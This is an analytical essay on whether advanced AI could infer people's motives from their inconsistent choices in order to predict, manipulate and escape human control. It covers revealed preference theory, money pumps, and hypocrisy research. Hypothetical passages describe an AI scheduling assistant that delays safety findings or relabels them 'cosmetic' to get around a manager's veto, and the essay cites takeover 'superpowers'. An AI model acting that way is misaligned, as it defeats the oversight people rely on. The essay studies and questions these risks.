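# Could advanced AI predict and manipulate people from their choices and inconsistencies?

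## What is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

People often act against what they say about themselves. Someone who wants to save money spends it, and someone who calls a deadline unimportant works through the night to meet it. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have long studied such mismatches, mostly to find out what people want. Software now records much of what people write, buy, watch and approve, and some argue that a capable enough AI system could use those records to work out what really drives a person, predict what they will do, and manipulate them. Such a system could then easily get around human instructions and plans for controlling it.

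AI developers already infer people's preferences from their choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers from a language model, and the developer trains the model toward the answers they pick. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces this practice to revealed preference theory, the part of economics that uses people's choices to work out what they want.

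### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. People's words and deeds diverge, and their choices conflict with one another, in ways that an observer can record.
2. These divergences identify people's motives.
3. Knowing a person's motives gives accurate predictions of what that individual will do.
4. Accurate prediction gives the power to steer.
5. People whom an AI can predict and steer cannot give instructions or make plans that hold against it.

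A manager at a software company says that safety comes before deadlines. When engineers bring her releases with unresolved safety findings, she sends them back if the release date is three months away but approves every one if it is near. Her approvals conflict with her words, and they also seem to conflict with her earlier refusals, since a finding that stopped a release in March goes through in June. Anyone with access to the approval log can see both conflicts. The next steps in the argument are that the log also shows why she does it, and that knowing why is enough to forecast her next decision, not just the average manager's. The final steps are that whoever can forecast the decision can change it, and that her safety rule is therefore worthless against such a forecaster.

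The argument needs all five premises to be true, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who gave each premise a probability of 0.8, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all five together a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. That is only the probability that this argument holds, and AI could also predict and manipulate people in other ways. An AI system might predict the manager's approvals from her record without knowing her motives, or influence her with a method that works on nearly everyone. Refuting one premise would therefore defeat this argument without showing that its conclusion is false.

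Parts of the argument are more than a decade old. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described several "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of that chapter, lists social manipulation, which would help an AI escape human control and win support, and strategizing, which includes overcoming opposition. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization. The summary also includes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. In *Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a capable AI would be hard to fool and would notice ways around its overseers, but they base this on prediction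 and steering in general and don't draw on human hypocrisy.

Others accept less of the claim. *Risks from AI persuasion* calls persuasion and manipulation a natural, profitable and easily trained use of machine-learning models, but also gives an evolutionary argument that humans should not be easy for an untrusted party to exploit. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, grants that current models change people's minds in experiments. He doubts that they will have much influence outside experiments, because getting someone's attention is hard and changing a view they already hold is harder.

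### Preferences, motives and policies

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparison in which a person prefers X to Y. A stated preference is what a person says she wants, values or intends. A revealed preference is what her choices imply she wants, given assumptions about her options and beliefs. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which applies the distinction to language models, notes that stated preferences lean toward ideals and socially desirable answers, while revealed preferences emerge under constraints and trade-offs. People may also be bad at putting their preferences into words, which is how *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) explains its finding that people conveyed their preferences to an AI more effectively through choices than through written statements.

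The inference depends heavily on the assumptions about the manager's options and beliefs. To conclude from her signature that she ranks the date above safety, we have to assume that she thought the finding was serious and was free to refuse. If she thought it was trivial, she might have signed even if she ranks safety first.

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. On that definition, the manager could not secretly prefer safety while approving the releases, because the approvals would be her preference. Economists have largely not followed him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Dietrich and List (2012) argue in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* that preferences and beliefs are real phenomena behind behaviour, on a par with electrons in physics. Francesco Guala rejects both views and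 treats preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have many underlying causes.

This dispute affects the premise that divergences identify motives. A motive is the goal or value that explains why a person acts, as distinct from the pattern of the acts. If Samuelson's definition were complete, no motive would lie behind the pattern. If Guala is right, something does, but the same disposition can have different causes, so inferring the cause from the disposition takes a further step.

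The full pattern is a policy, meaning a description of what an agent does in each situation. The manager's policy for release decisions is to send the release back when the date is far off and approve it when the date is near. This policy does not include her motive. A prediction is a forecast, fixed before the event, of what a particular person will do in a particular situation. It is most useful with a probability attached, so that someone can score it afterwards.

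### Why words and deeds come apart

A gap between words and deeds is any difference between a person's stated and revealed preferences, whatever its cause. Hypocrisy is the cause that comes to mind first, but Szabados and Soifer (1999), in *Hypocrisy, Change of Mind, and Weakness of Will*, point out that all three phenomena in their title typically involve such a gap, and that the boundaries between them are fuzzy. The manager's approvals could come from any of these:

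- Hypocrisy: she has never cared about safety and talks about it because customers admire her for it.
- Weakness of will: each time she judges that she ought to refuse, signs anyway, and regrets it.
- Self-ignorance: she sincerely thinks she is strict and has never compared her decisions with the calendar.
- Error: she believes that the engineers have fixed the findings, because the tracking page is out of date.
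- Outside pressure: the chief executive has told her that one more delay will cost her the job.
- Change of mind: since coining the slogan she has concluded that quick fixes after release protect users better.

The list leaves out conflicts between a person's values, as when a vegetarian eats meat to please a grandmother.

Hypocrisy here means professing a standard that one does not hold or try to keep, while taking credit for it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) describes one tradition that defines hypocrisy by pretence and another that defines it by making exceptions. *The Character of the Hypocrite* covers both by defining it as using a double standard to take a wrongful advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will* describes weak-willed action as action against one's own better judgment, which requires actually holding that judgment.

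Two cases in *Hypocrisy is Vicious, Value-Expressing Inconsistency* show that an inconsistent act alone reveals little about a person. A preacher who sincerely condemns something, does it once, confesses and resigns is weak-willed but not a hypocrite. If he keeps doing it, feels guilty each time, makes no serious effort to stop and goes on blaming others, the paper counts him as a hypocrite, even though his guilt is real. The paper also describes a geologist who calls working for oil companies immoral, hears about a $500,000 starting salary, and takes such a job weeks later, saying that the science turned out to be less clear than she thought. The salary may have led her to read more and change her mind because of what she read, or it may have biased how she read the evidence.

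Ordinary speakers draw similar distinctions, though not consistently. Alicke, Gordon and Rose (2012), in *Hypocrisy*, gave 959 psychology students short scenarios and asked whether the person in each was a hypocrite. In one, an anti-drug campaigner takes painkillers. 11.9% called her a hypocrite if she had a severe back injury, gave in once and never did it again. The figure was 45.5% if the injury led to addiction, 64.4% if she took the drugs once at a party because her friends were taking them, and 91.8% if she took them repeatedly for pleasure. But 83.2% called a priest a hypocrite for breaking his own teaching on adultery once, after months of resistance. The respondents were all students at one university, and the survey measures how people use the word "hypocrite", not what motivates anyone. Still, an observer whose records show only "campaigner took painkillers" would have the same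 entry for all four versions of her story.

### Steering, persuasion and manipulation

Steering, the broadest of these terms, means changing a person's choices, by any means, toward a target someone else has set. Persuasion, as Simon uses the word, works by giving reasons the person can inspect and reject. Manipulation is steering that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, typically by deception or pressure.

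The use of "persuasion" and "manipulation" varies, which matters when comparing experiments. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses "persuasion" to cover both rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion changes behaviour, beliefs or preferences by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation changes them by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the two are hard to separate in practice, since a fitness coach, for example, may cite solid evidence about exercise and shame the client's body in the same conversation.

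*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines the influencing system as well as its messages. It proposes four criteria: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Suppose the manager's company uses an AI assistant to schedule her reviews, and its developers reward it during training for releases that ship on time.

The assistant has an incentive to influence the manager if doing so raises its reward. Carroll and colleagues define this incentive with a causal diagram, a graph of what affects what. A system has an incentive to control X when a path runs from its actions through X to its reward. Here a path runs from the assistant's scheduling through the manager's decision to the on-time release. An incentive does not guarantee that the system will act on it, and a system could also manipulate someone by chance without one.

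In their sense, a system intends an effect if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. This requires no claim about consciousness. One possible test is to change the circumstances. If late scheduling stopped producing approvals and the assistant switched to another tactic that did, planning would be a better explanation than accident. Researchers have no agreed way to measure intent.

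Under one proposal, an action harms someone if they would have been better off on balance without it. Applying this test requires a baseline for comparison, and choosing one involves value judgments. For example, switching organ-donor forms from opt-in to opt-out greatly raises registrations because people tend to keep the default, and people disagree about whether that wrongs anybody.

Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably a prerequisite for manipulation. If the manager knows about the influence, the assistant has persuaded her if she meaningfully assents and coerced her if she does not. They leave open what exactly she must be unaware of. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) gives one answer by defining AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user.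 But *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) warns against tying manipulation too closely to covertness and gives guilt trips as the counterexample, since a person can recognize one and still give in. The definition from El-Sayed and colleagues handles that case better because it depends on what the influence exploits, not on whether anyone noticed.

Deception is one kind of manipulation on both accounts, but true statements can also manipulate people. Carroll and colleagues give the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real, recent crashes.

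### Four different things to do to one manager

An observer needs the manager's past decisions and the release calendar to predict what she will do. The rule "she approves when the release date is near" could be right every time, whether she is a hypocrite or a frightened employee.

To explain her behavior, an investigator needs evidence that separates those cases. The investigator might correct the tracking page and see whether she starts refusing, or watch what she does while the chief executive is on leave. Even a good explanation can leave her behavior hard to forecast. A colleague who knows that she approves releases out of fear of the chief executive, but doesn't know when the chief executive will next call her, may predict her decisions less accurately than the calendar rule does.

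Steering a person requires a means of influencing her decisions. The scheduling assistant has one because it can choose the day on which a release reaches the manager's desk. An outside analyst with a perfect forecast but read-only access to the log does not. Influence also does not require a forecast of the individual. The change to the organ-donor forms worked without a profile of any donor, and switching the default on the company's review form from "hold" to "approve" might work without a profile of the manager.

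To outmanoeuvre her, the assistant would need an aim that conflicts with hers and a way around her plan that she cannot block in time. Suppose she tells it to stop any release with an open safety finding unless she signs it off, and it then holds back every finding until the last day. She could respond by refusing submissions in the final ten days, or by giving a veto to a colleague who is not responsible for the deadline. The forecast would still be correct, because she would sign if the choice were hers alone, but the release would not go out. The assistant could also get around her without predicting her behaviour, by labelling serious findings "cosmetic" so that they never reach her. This would work however strict she was.

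## What do inconsistent choices reveal, and can someone profit from them?

The manager who returns a release in March and approves a similar one in June may not be contradicting herself, because refusing had little downside in March but would have meant missing the release date in June. Similarly, someone who buys less coffee when the price doubles is not being inconsistent. To call two choices inconsistent, an observer has to know what the person would have given up by choosing each alternative at the time. An approval log rarely contains that information, but a supermarket's records do, at least roughly, and economists have a precise theory of when purchases contradict each other.

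### When two purchases contradict each other

The theory starts from a list of purchases and the prices at the time of each. Samuelson proposed in 1938 that a purchase also gives information about what the shopper didn't buy. If she buys basket x when basket y would have cost the same or less, economists say that x is revealed preferred to y. In symbols, the condition is p·x ≥ p·y, where p is the prices on that day and p·x is the cost of x at those prices. If y was strictly cheaper, the revealed preference is strict, because she could have bought y and something extra for the same money.

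Suppose a shopper buys only apples and pears, and write (2,4) for two apples and four pears. Her two shopping trips look like this:

| Price of an apple, a pear | Cost of (2,4) | Cost of (4,2) | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 10 | 8 | (2,4) |
| 2, 1 | 8 | 10 | (4,2) |

On the first trip she pays 10 for (2,4) when (4,2) costs 8, so (2,4) is strictly revealed preferred to (4,2). The second trip reveals the opposite. If she always prefers having more, no fixed ranking of baskets fits both purchases.

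Under the weak axiom of revealed preference, if basket x is revealed preferred to basket y, then y must not be strictly revealed preferred to x. The generalised axiom, which the economist Hal Varian formulated in 1982, extends this rule to chains of baskets. If each basket in a chain is revealed preferred to the next, then the last must not be strictly revealed preferred to the first.

### What passing the test proves

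The generalised axiom is important because of a theorem Sydney Afriat proved in 1967. A utility function assigns a number to every basket, with higher numbers for baskets the shopper likes more. In modern terms, Afriat showed that a finite list of purchases satisfies the axiom if and only if some utility function fits it, meaning that every basket she bought has the highest number among those she could have bought for the same money.

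Under the theorem, if any utility function of this kind fits, so does one that is continuous, rises with every good and is concave (roughly, extra units add less and less), which *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) calls remarkable. Purchases like these can therefore never refute the extra properties on their own. The theorem assumes that the shopper always wants a bit more of something, as *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) points out. Without that assumption, a utility function that gives every basket the same number would "fit" any purchases.

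A pass proves less about the person than it may seem to. Take a second shopper who buys the same two baskets the other way round: (4,2) for 8 when apples cost 1 and pears 2, and (2,4) for 8 when the prices are swapped. She passes, since each time the other basket would have cost 10. What will she buy when both fruits cost 1 and she has 6 to spend? With x apples and y pears, these three utility functions all fit her two purchases:

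- x times y, which predicts (3,3).
- The smaller of x + 2y and 1.6x + 0.8y, which predicts (4,2).
- The smaller of x + 2y and 2.5x + 1.25y, which predicts (2,4).

More purchases would narrow the range, but *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that many utility functions may fit any finite data set. The numbers also only rank the baskets. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), any increasing transformation of a fitting function fits equally well, so the test cannot measure how strongly she prefers one basket to another.

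Passing a consistency test also does not show that a person was maximising anything. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people whose choices looked like utility maximisation were often following rules of thumb that produced the same pattern. A formal proof shows that behaviour alone does not determine the motives behind a person's preferences either.

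### The money pump

Choices that fail the test look more useful to an exploiter. *Money pumping* describes a money pump as a series of trades in which the victim is willing to make each trade but ends up back where she started with less money.

*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) uses this idea to measure how inconsistent a person's choices are. Suppose a trader who already owns one (2,4) basket meets the first shopper. When apples cost 1 and pears 2, he sells her his basket for 10 and buys (4,2) in the shop for 8. When the prices swap, he sells her (4,2) for 10 and buys (2,4) for 8. He again owns one (2,4) basket and has made 4.

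The money pump index divides that profit by what she spent. With pₖ and xₖ for the prices and the basket at step k of the cycle, and the last step leading back to the first:

MPI = Σ pₖ·(xₖ − xₖ₊₁) / Σ pₖ·xₖ

Here the top is (10 − 8) + (10 − 8) = 4 and the bottom is 10 + 10 = 20, so the index is 4/20, or 20%.

The first shopper pays the trader 20 in total, exactly what she paid in the shop, so she spends no more than usual. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) attributes the trader's profit to a saving she missed. She could have bought the same two baskets in the opposite order for 16, which is what the second shopper paid, and the trader keeps the difference.

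Lanier and colleagues also show that a money pump does not require contradictory choices. Suppose a shopper buys one unit each of two festive goods when both cost 1, and two units of each during the holidays, when both cost 2. A trader buys two of each before the holidays and sells them to her during the holidays, and does the reverse with one of each. The trader loses 2 in the first round and gains 4 in the second, ending up 2 ahead. Yet the shopper's choices satisfy the generalised axiom, because the amount she spent in the first period would not have bought the bigger basket, and it is sensible to want more of something at a festival. The axiom rules out a narrower kind of pump, in which the trader never loses money in any round and gains in at least one.

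### How inconsistent are real shoppers?

Echenique and colleagues applied the index to 494 households that shopped at four grocery stores in a large city in the American Midwest between June 1991 and June 1993. Checkout scanners recorded 103,345 transactions. To reduce the effect of stockpiling, the researchers grouped each household's purchases into 26 four-week periods, then looked for cycles of two, three or four periods.

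About 80% of the households, 396 in all, violated the generalised axiom. All but one of these also violated the weak axiom, so checking longer chains of choices identified only one more violating household. The violations were mostly small. Among violating households, the mean index was 6.09% and the median 5.91%, or about $12.80 on an average monthly food bill of $213.

Even that figure overstates what an exploiter could earn, because it covers only the periods in which a household's choices were inconsistent. The median violating household had three violations in two years. If each involved two separate months, a perfectly placed trader would have made roughly 6 × $12.80, or $77, before storage and transport costs. That is 1.5% of the roughly $5,100 the household spent on food over the same period.

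Some of the violations may not be real. The researchers used shelf prices, but because of coupons, about 14% of transactions were at a different price. They tested whether errors the size of typical coupon discounts could explain the violations, and found none too large to explain this way at the usual 5% level. About 5% of the violations stood out only when they assumed errors a fifth of that size. They say the test leans towards excusing violations, so it does not show that the households were consistent. But a trader working from the same records could not tell which contradictions came from the shoppers' choices and which came from the price data.

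Random choices can also pass the test. When Echenique and colleagues replaced the real purchases with random ones on the same budgets, on average only three or four of the 494 simulated households violated the axiom. They see this as a flaw in using random choice as a benchmark, since random behaviour can come very close to rational behaviour. Even if they are right, passing the test in this data set was weak evidence that a household had chosen carefully.

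Chen and colleagues had data that distinguished real shoppers from random ones much better. They studied the meat and vegetable purchases of 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China over 24 months, and scored each customer on an efficiency index from 0 to 1. A score of 0.95 means that some utility function ranks each chosen basket above anything more than 5% cheaper; the first fruit shopper would score 0.8. Here too, most people contradicted themselves, but mostly by small amounts. Only 15.5% of the customers had no violations, but the average score was 0.946. Just 6.2% of the simulated random shoppers scored above 0.9.

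### Is finding the contradictions the hard part?

A more capable AI would have a clear advantage if exploiters were short of computing power. With 26 periods there are about 4.4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, so Echenique and colleagues stopped at a length of four. In a comment on the Echenique paper, Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues (2013) proved that computing the mean or median index over all cycles is computationally hard, meaning that no known method does it exactly in a reasonable time on large data sets. They proposed using the largest and smallest index instead, which a computer can find quickly.

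Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, has since found a way to estimate the mean index by random sampling. For the same American households, the estimate was 6.07%, compared with 6.10% from the short cycles alone. On average, a household's smallest index was 3.4% and its largest was 9.4%.

The hardness result matters to researchers who want a fair average, but an exploiter only needs the most profitable set of trades. Lanier and colleagues show that linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the largest total he could make without losing money in any round. This total can differ a lot from the other measures. In one of their examples, the single most profitable cycle yields 5, but a trader who skips it and runs two smaller cycles makes 8. In another, a slight change to one purchase removes two small violations out of four, which raises the average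 profit per violation from 1.5 to about 2. A high average index is therefore a poor guide to how much someone could take from a shopper. Ordinary computers can already calculate the largest total, so a lack of intelligence is probably not what stops people from running money pumps on grocery shoppers.

### What a real exploiter would need

Echenique and colleagues call their trader "a fictional character". They take no position on whether such traders would drive inconsistent consumers out of the market, a question on which economists disagree.

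The index adds up what a trader would have made if he had known both purchases in advance, but a real trader sees the contradiction only after the second purchase. To profit, he needs the shopper to make the same inconsistent choices again and the prices to swing back in the right order. He can wait for the prices to change or set them himself. But a seller with that much power over what a shopper pays can make money more simply by charging her more, which also works on perfectly consistent people.

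Suppose someone owns A and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the standard money pump, a trader offers her C in exchange for A and a penny, then B for C and a penny, then A for B and a penny. She likes each swap but ends up with A again, three pennies poorer. The trader also needs many trades, since each one earns little, and a victim who doesn't notice.

If she knows which offers are coming, she can work backwards. If she held B at the last step, she would pay to trade it for A. Accepting B at the second step would therefore leave her with A, and she prefers C to A. So she refuses the second offer and keeps C, having paid only one penny for something she preferred to what she had.

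*Money Pump with Foresight* confirms that looking ahead in this way stops the standard pump, but presents a second pump that foresight cannot stop. The second pump works only if the exploiter is persistent. This is more worrying with software than with a human trader, because software can keep making offers at almost no cost. It then matters whether the victim can stop dealing with the exploiter altogether, as it does in repeated games generally.

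People also become more consistent with practice. In the Chinese study, customers who shopped more often made more consistent purchases. In an experiment, the same customers made 22 decisions about dividing money between two risky accounts, and their average efficiency score rose from 0.967 in the first half to 0.981 in the second. These results suggest that people become less inconsistent over the repeated choices an exploiter would need. But no one in these studies was trying to exploit the customers, so neither result shows people learning to resist an exploiter.

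### Does inconsistency mark out a person?

The argument about AI depends on a person's contradictions being clues to that person, so they should show up in more than one part of her life. Evidence that shoppers as a group are slightly inconsistent is not enough to support it.

Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing customers' consistency in the supermarket with their consistency in the experiment on risky accounts. The two were uncorrelated on all four indices. In a separate statistical test, 77% of customers behaved approximately like utility maximisers in the experiment and only 23% did in the supermarket. Those who did so in the experiment were no more likely than the others to do so in the supermarket. Correlations were low even within the supermarket. Customers' scores for 2018 and 2019 had a correlation of only 0.11 with their scores for the next two years.

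Noisy measurement lowers such correlations, and those within the supermarket rose when the researchers made stronger assumptions about shoppers' preferences. But the correlation between supermarket and experiment stayed close to zero. An AI that found someone inconsistent in buying vegetables would therefore have learned very little about how she handles risk, let alone safety findings.

Group differences are not dependable either. In the American data, the violations were more severe among older, poorer and less educated households, but in the Chinese data, age, income and education had no clear effect on consistency in the shop.

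Changing tastes can also make choices look contradictory. If a shopper's preferences differ between spring and autumn, a test that assumes one fixed ranking may count her as inconsistent even though each purchase suited her when she made it. Echenique and colleagues found no sign of this in ice cream purchases. The average index was 1.52% between summer and winter, lower than the 2.16% between winter and spring, neither of which is peak season for ice cream. Chen and colleagues did find seasonal shifts. Preferences in spring differed from those in autumn and winter as customers moved from meat towards vegetables. Preferences also differed between mealtimes and other hours, and between discounted and full-price goods. These shifts were small, but a trader who mistook one for a lasting inconsistency would be left with goods the customer no longer wanted.

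### The objection from beliefs

So far the shopper has known what she was buying. Suppose instead that before her first trip she heard a rumour that the apples were contaminated, and before her second she learned it was false. It would be reasonable for her to avoid apples the first time and buy plenty the second, but her receipts would be the same as before and would still fail the axiom.

The economist Amartya Sen, in 1973, and the philosopher Daniel Hausman, from 2000 on, raised this kind of objection to revealed preference theory. A purchase, like the manager's signature, reveals a preference only in combination with beliefs. Beliefs are mental states, so on this view preferences cannot simply be patterns of choice.

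Thoma (2021), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts part of this objection but argues that it establishes only a "limited mentalism", which concerns how economists describe the options. Economists would describe the basket the fruit shopper turned down on her first trip as "four possibly contaminated apples and two pears". The basket she bought on the second trip, four safe apples and two pears, would then be a different option, so her choices would not contradict each other. Economists would need to know how the shopper saw her options, but could still treat her preferences as patterns in her choices among them. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, rejects the recent defences of the theory, including Thoma's, and finds it surprising that the theory has survived its critics for so long.

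Whether the rumour belongs in her beliefs or in the description of the apples, it isn't on the receipt, so someone trying to understand her from her records would miss it either way. More receipts from that week wouldn't help, because they would also record the purchases without the reason for them. The observer needs other evidence, such as whether she had read about the contamination. The obvious way to get it is to ask her, but then the observer is relying on her own account of herself, which the argument from inconsistency was meant to avoid.

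## What does a gap between words and deeds say about a person's motives?

An observer who doesn't trust the software manager's account of herself could still compare her slogan with her approvals and treat the mismatch as a clue to her motives. The clue is weaker if many other explanations would produce the same mismatch. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can be used to calculate how strong the clue is.

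### One approval, three explanations

Suppose the observer has three explanations in mind:

- A: she does not value safety.
- B: she values it but yields to pressure.
- C: she believes the releases are safe.

He has no reason to favour any of them, so he gives each a probability of one third. Then he sees her approve a release just before its date. Say that she would do this with probability 0.95 under A, 0.85 under B and 0.90 under C. To update, he multiplies each starting probability by the chance of an approval under that explanation, and divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. For A, this gives:

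P(A | approval) = (⅓ × 0.95) / (⅓ × 0.95 + ⅓ × 0.85 + ⅓ × 0.90) ≈ 0.35

Next, the company lifts the deadline on a similar release, and she refuses to sign. The observer updates again, starting from where the approval left him:

| | A: does not value safety | B: yields to pressure | C: believes it is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Chance of approving near a deadline | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
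| Probability after the approval | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Chance of refusing with no deadline | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Probability after the refusal | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.19 |

Her approval, the gap between her words and her deeds, changed each probability by less than two percentage points because all three explanations predicted it. Her refusal raised the probability of B from 0.31 to 0.71 because the explanations predicted different things about what she would do without a deadline.

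More approvals of the same kind help only slowly. After ten of them, A would stand at 0.52, C at 0.30 and B at 0.17. Even this slow gain assumes that each approval is separate evidence, which isn't true if all ten rely on the same out-of-date tracking page. If the refusal came after those ten approvals, B would lead again at 0.55.

These probabilities are invented, and the result depends heavily on the manager's chance of refusing under A. A manager who doesn't care about safety but enjoys being admired for it might well refuse when she loses nothing by refusing. If that chance were 0.60 instead of 0.10, the final probabilities would be 0.40 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.13 for C, and the observer would be close to guessing. To tell A from B, he would have to change something else, such as whether anyone will hear about her decision. He can't work out from behaviour alone how each kind of manager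 would act, so he has to assume it.

This supports the argument about AI in one respect. An observer can learn more about the manager by comparing her approvals with her earlier refusals than by comparing them with her slogan, provided the observer knows what changed in between.

### Nine wins in ten with a fair coin

Psychologists have tried to separate explanations like A and B by deliberately changing the conditions. The best-known attempts come from C. Daniel Batson of the University of Kansas and his colleagues. One of their papers, *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?*, defines moral hypocrisy as the goal of appearing moral while avoiding, if possible, the sacrifices that being moral requires. In overpowered integrity, a person intends to be moral but gives up once those sacrifices become clear. The paper reports evidence of both.

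*In a Very Different Voice* (Batson et al., 1997) reports three small studies with 80 female undergraduates. The experimenters asked each student to divide two tasks between herself and another participant. One task earned a raffle ticket for a $30 prize, and the other was dull and earned nothing. The student decided alone, and the experimenters told her that the other participant would never know that anyone had chosen. *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (Sie, 2015) describes the design in detail. In the first study, 16 of 20 students took the better task. On a scale from 1 (not morally right) to 9 (morally right), they rated their own decision 4.4 on average, while those who gave the better task away averaged 8.4.

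The experimenters then gave participants a coin to flip if they wished, and told them that earlier participants had thought it fairest to give both people an equal chance. Half flipped the coin. About 90% of them took the better task, the same share as among those who didn't flip. Ten honest flips would produce nine or more wins only about once in a hundred tries, so some people must have lost the toss and taken the better task anyway. As a group, the people who flipped still rated their decision at 7.11, against 3.56 for those who didn't.

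This result describes a group and is hard to apply to one person. If ten people flip the coin, about five should win the better task honestly. If nine end up with it, roughly five won it and four overrode the coin. A record that shows only "flipped the coin, took the better task" is therefore slightly more likely than not to belong to someone who obeyed the coin. The honest winners' motives are just as hard to infer. Most of the losers cheated, and many of the winners might have done the same if they had lost, but their records show no gap because they were lucky.

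Batson's group then varied the conditions, with these results in Sie's account:

- When poor performance on a task could bring electric shocks, only 30% used the coin, and the share taking the better task rose to 100%.
- When participants heard that the other person would learn how they had assigned the tasks, 80% used the coin, but the tasks ended up divided as before.
- Labelling the two sides of the coin, so that nobody could be confused about who had won, made no difference.
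- With a mirror in the room, which makes people more aware of themselves, the surplus of wins disappeared. Among those who left the coin alone, the share taking the better task fell to 62%.

An audience made people use the fair procedure more without making the outcome any fairer, as one would expect if they wanted to look fair. The mirror result suggests that they cheat partly by not comparing what they do with the standard they accept. Batson, Thompson and Chen (2002), in *Moral hypocrisy*, also tested whether the high self-ratings came only from people who had honestly won the coin flip, and found no support for that. The experimenters watched through a hidden opening to identify the people who overrode the coin. These people rated their decision at 5.56, still above the 3.89 of people who took the better task without flipping.

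Other researchers accept that people behave this way but dispute the motive. Lin and Miller (2021), in *A dynamic perspective on moral choice*, argue that people flip the coin hoping to get the better task with a clear conscience, and look for a justification for ignoring the result only after they lose. But in the three studies (256 participants) in *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?*, people agreed to let a coin decide only if they could fudge the result. The paper interprets this to mean that hypocrites know what they are doing. That doesn't quite refute Lin and Miller, because someone who hopes to win fairly also has a reason to avoid a coin toss whose result she would have to accept.

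Sie questions the standard itself. If two people kneel to pick up a stranger's groceries and both spot a bracelet at once, tossing a coin for it seems fair. But if one of them kneels first and sees it alone, she doesn't owe the other a toss. The participant who gets to assign the tasks may be more like the person who arrived first. On this reading, participants rated themselves as less moral because the experimenters had called the equal chance fair, although few of them live by such a rule. When Batson's group used the mirror without mentioning the standard beforehand, four participants in one small group said that the most moral choice was to give themselves the better task. Batson's group thought people bent the standard to fit their behaviour, but Sie thinks it isn't obvious that they held it in the first place.

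Specialists still disagree about what moved the participants, even with identical choices, a hidden observer and conditions chosen to separate the motives. The groups were often small. Repeating the design with many more people would address that, but it wouldn't settle whether participants held the standard themselves, because the experimenters supplied it in most of the experiments. An AI that scored the manager against her company's slogan would have the same problem if she had never agreed with the slogan.

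### What the words were for

People also make statements for a purpose, which can mislead an observer. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) propose that condemning a wrong signals that the speaker doesn't commit it, and that people dislike hypocrites for sending this signal falsely. In their first study, 619 people read about characters such as a runner on a team where someone took performance-enhancing drugs, or a student who might have cheated on a chemistry exam. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, readers thought better of a character who condemned the wrong, but only when they didn't know how the character had behaved.

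The later studies tested the explanation. Condemning a wrong improved a character's reputation more than saying "I don't do that". Readers also judged hypocrites more harshly than characters who lied directly about their conduct. The most telling comparison involved "honest hypocrites", who condemn something but admit that they sometimes do it. Their actions contradict their stated values just as much, yet readers judged them no worse than people who did the same thing without mentioning it. Readers were less lenient when the hypocrite admitted to an unrelated wrong instead.

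These experiments measured how people react to hypocrites, not the hypocrites' motives, but they help explain why a gap alone is weak evidence of motive. If the manager tells her engineers, "I put safety first, and I still sign too much in the last week", the gap between her words and her approvals is as wide as before, but she isn't claiming credit for something she doesn't do. To judge her motives, an observer would need to know who heard her words, what she gained from them and what else she admitted, none of which is in a log of approvals.

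Accusations of hypocrisy are also biased evidence. *The motivated appeal to hypocrisy* argues that people mostly point out inconsistencies when they want to dismiss a message that threatens them. If that's right, an AI that learned to spot hypocrites from online accusations would partly learn whose messages the accusers found threatening.

There is some evidence that a carefully measured gap between words and deeds can reveal an individual's motives. In *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation*, 61 people chose between earning more money and sparing someone electric shocks. At least a week later, they saw the same choices, always with the harmful option taken, and judged how blameworthy the person who chose it was. The researchers could then compare what each participant did with what he or she condemned. People who blamed more hypocritically also tended to be less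 motivated to help others. But the experimenters had fixed the options, the stakes and the questions, and a correlation across 61 people leaves a lot of doubt about any one of them.

### Sincere people who are wrong about themselves

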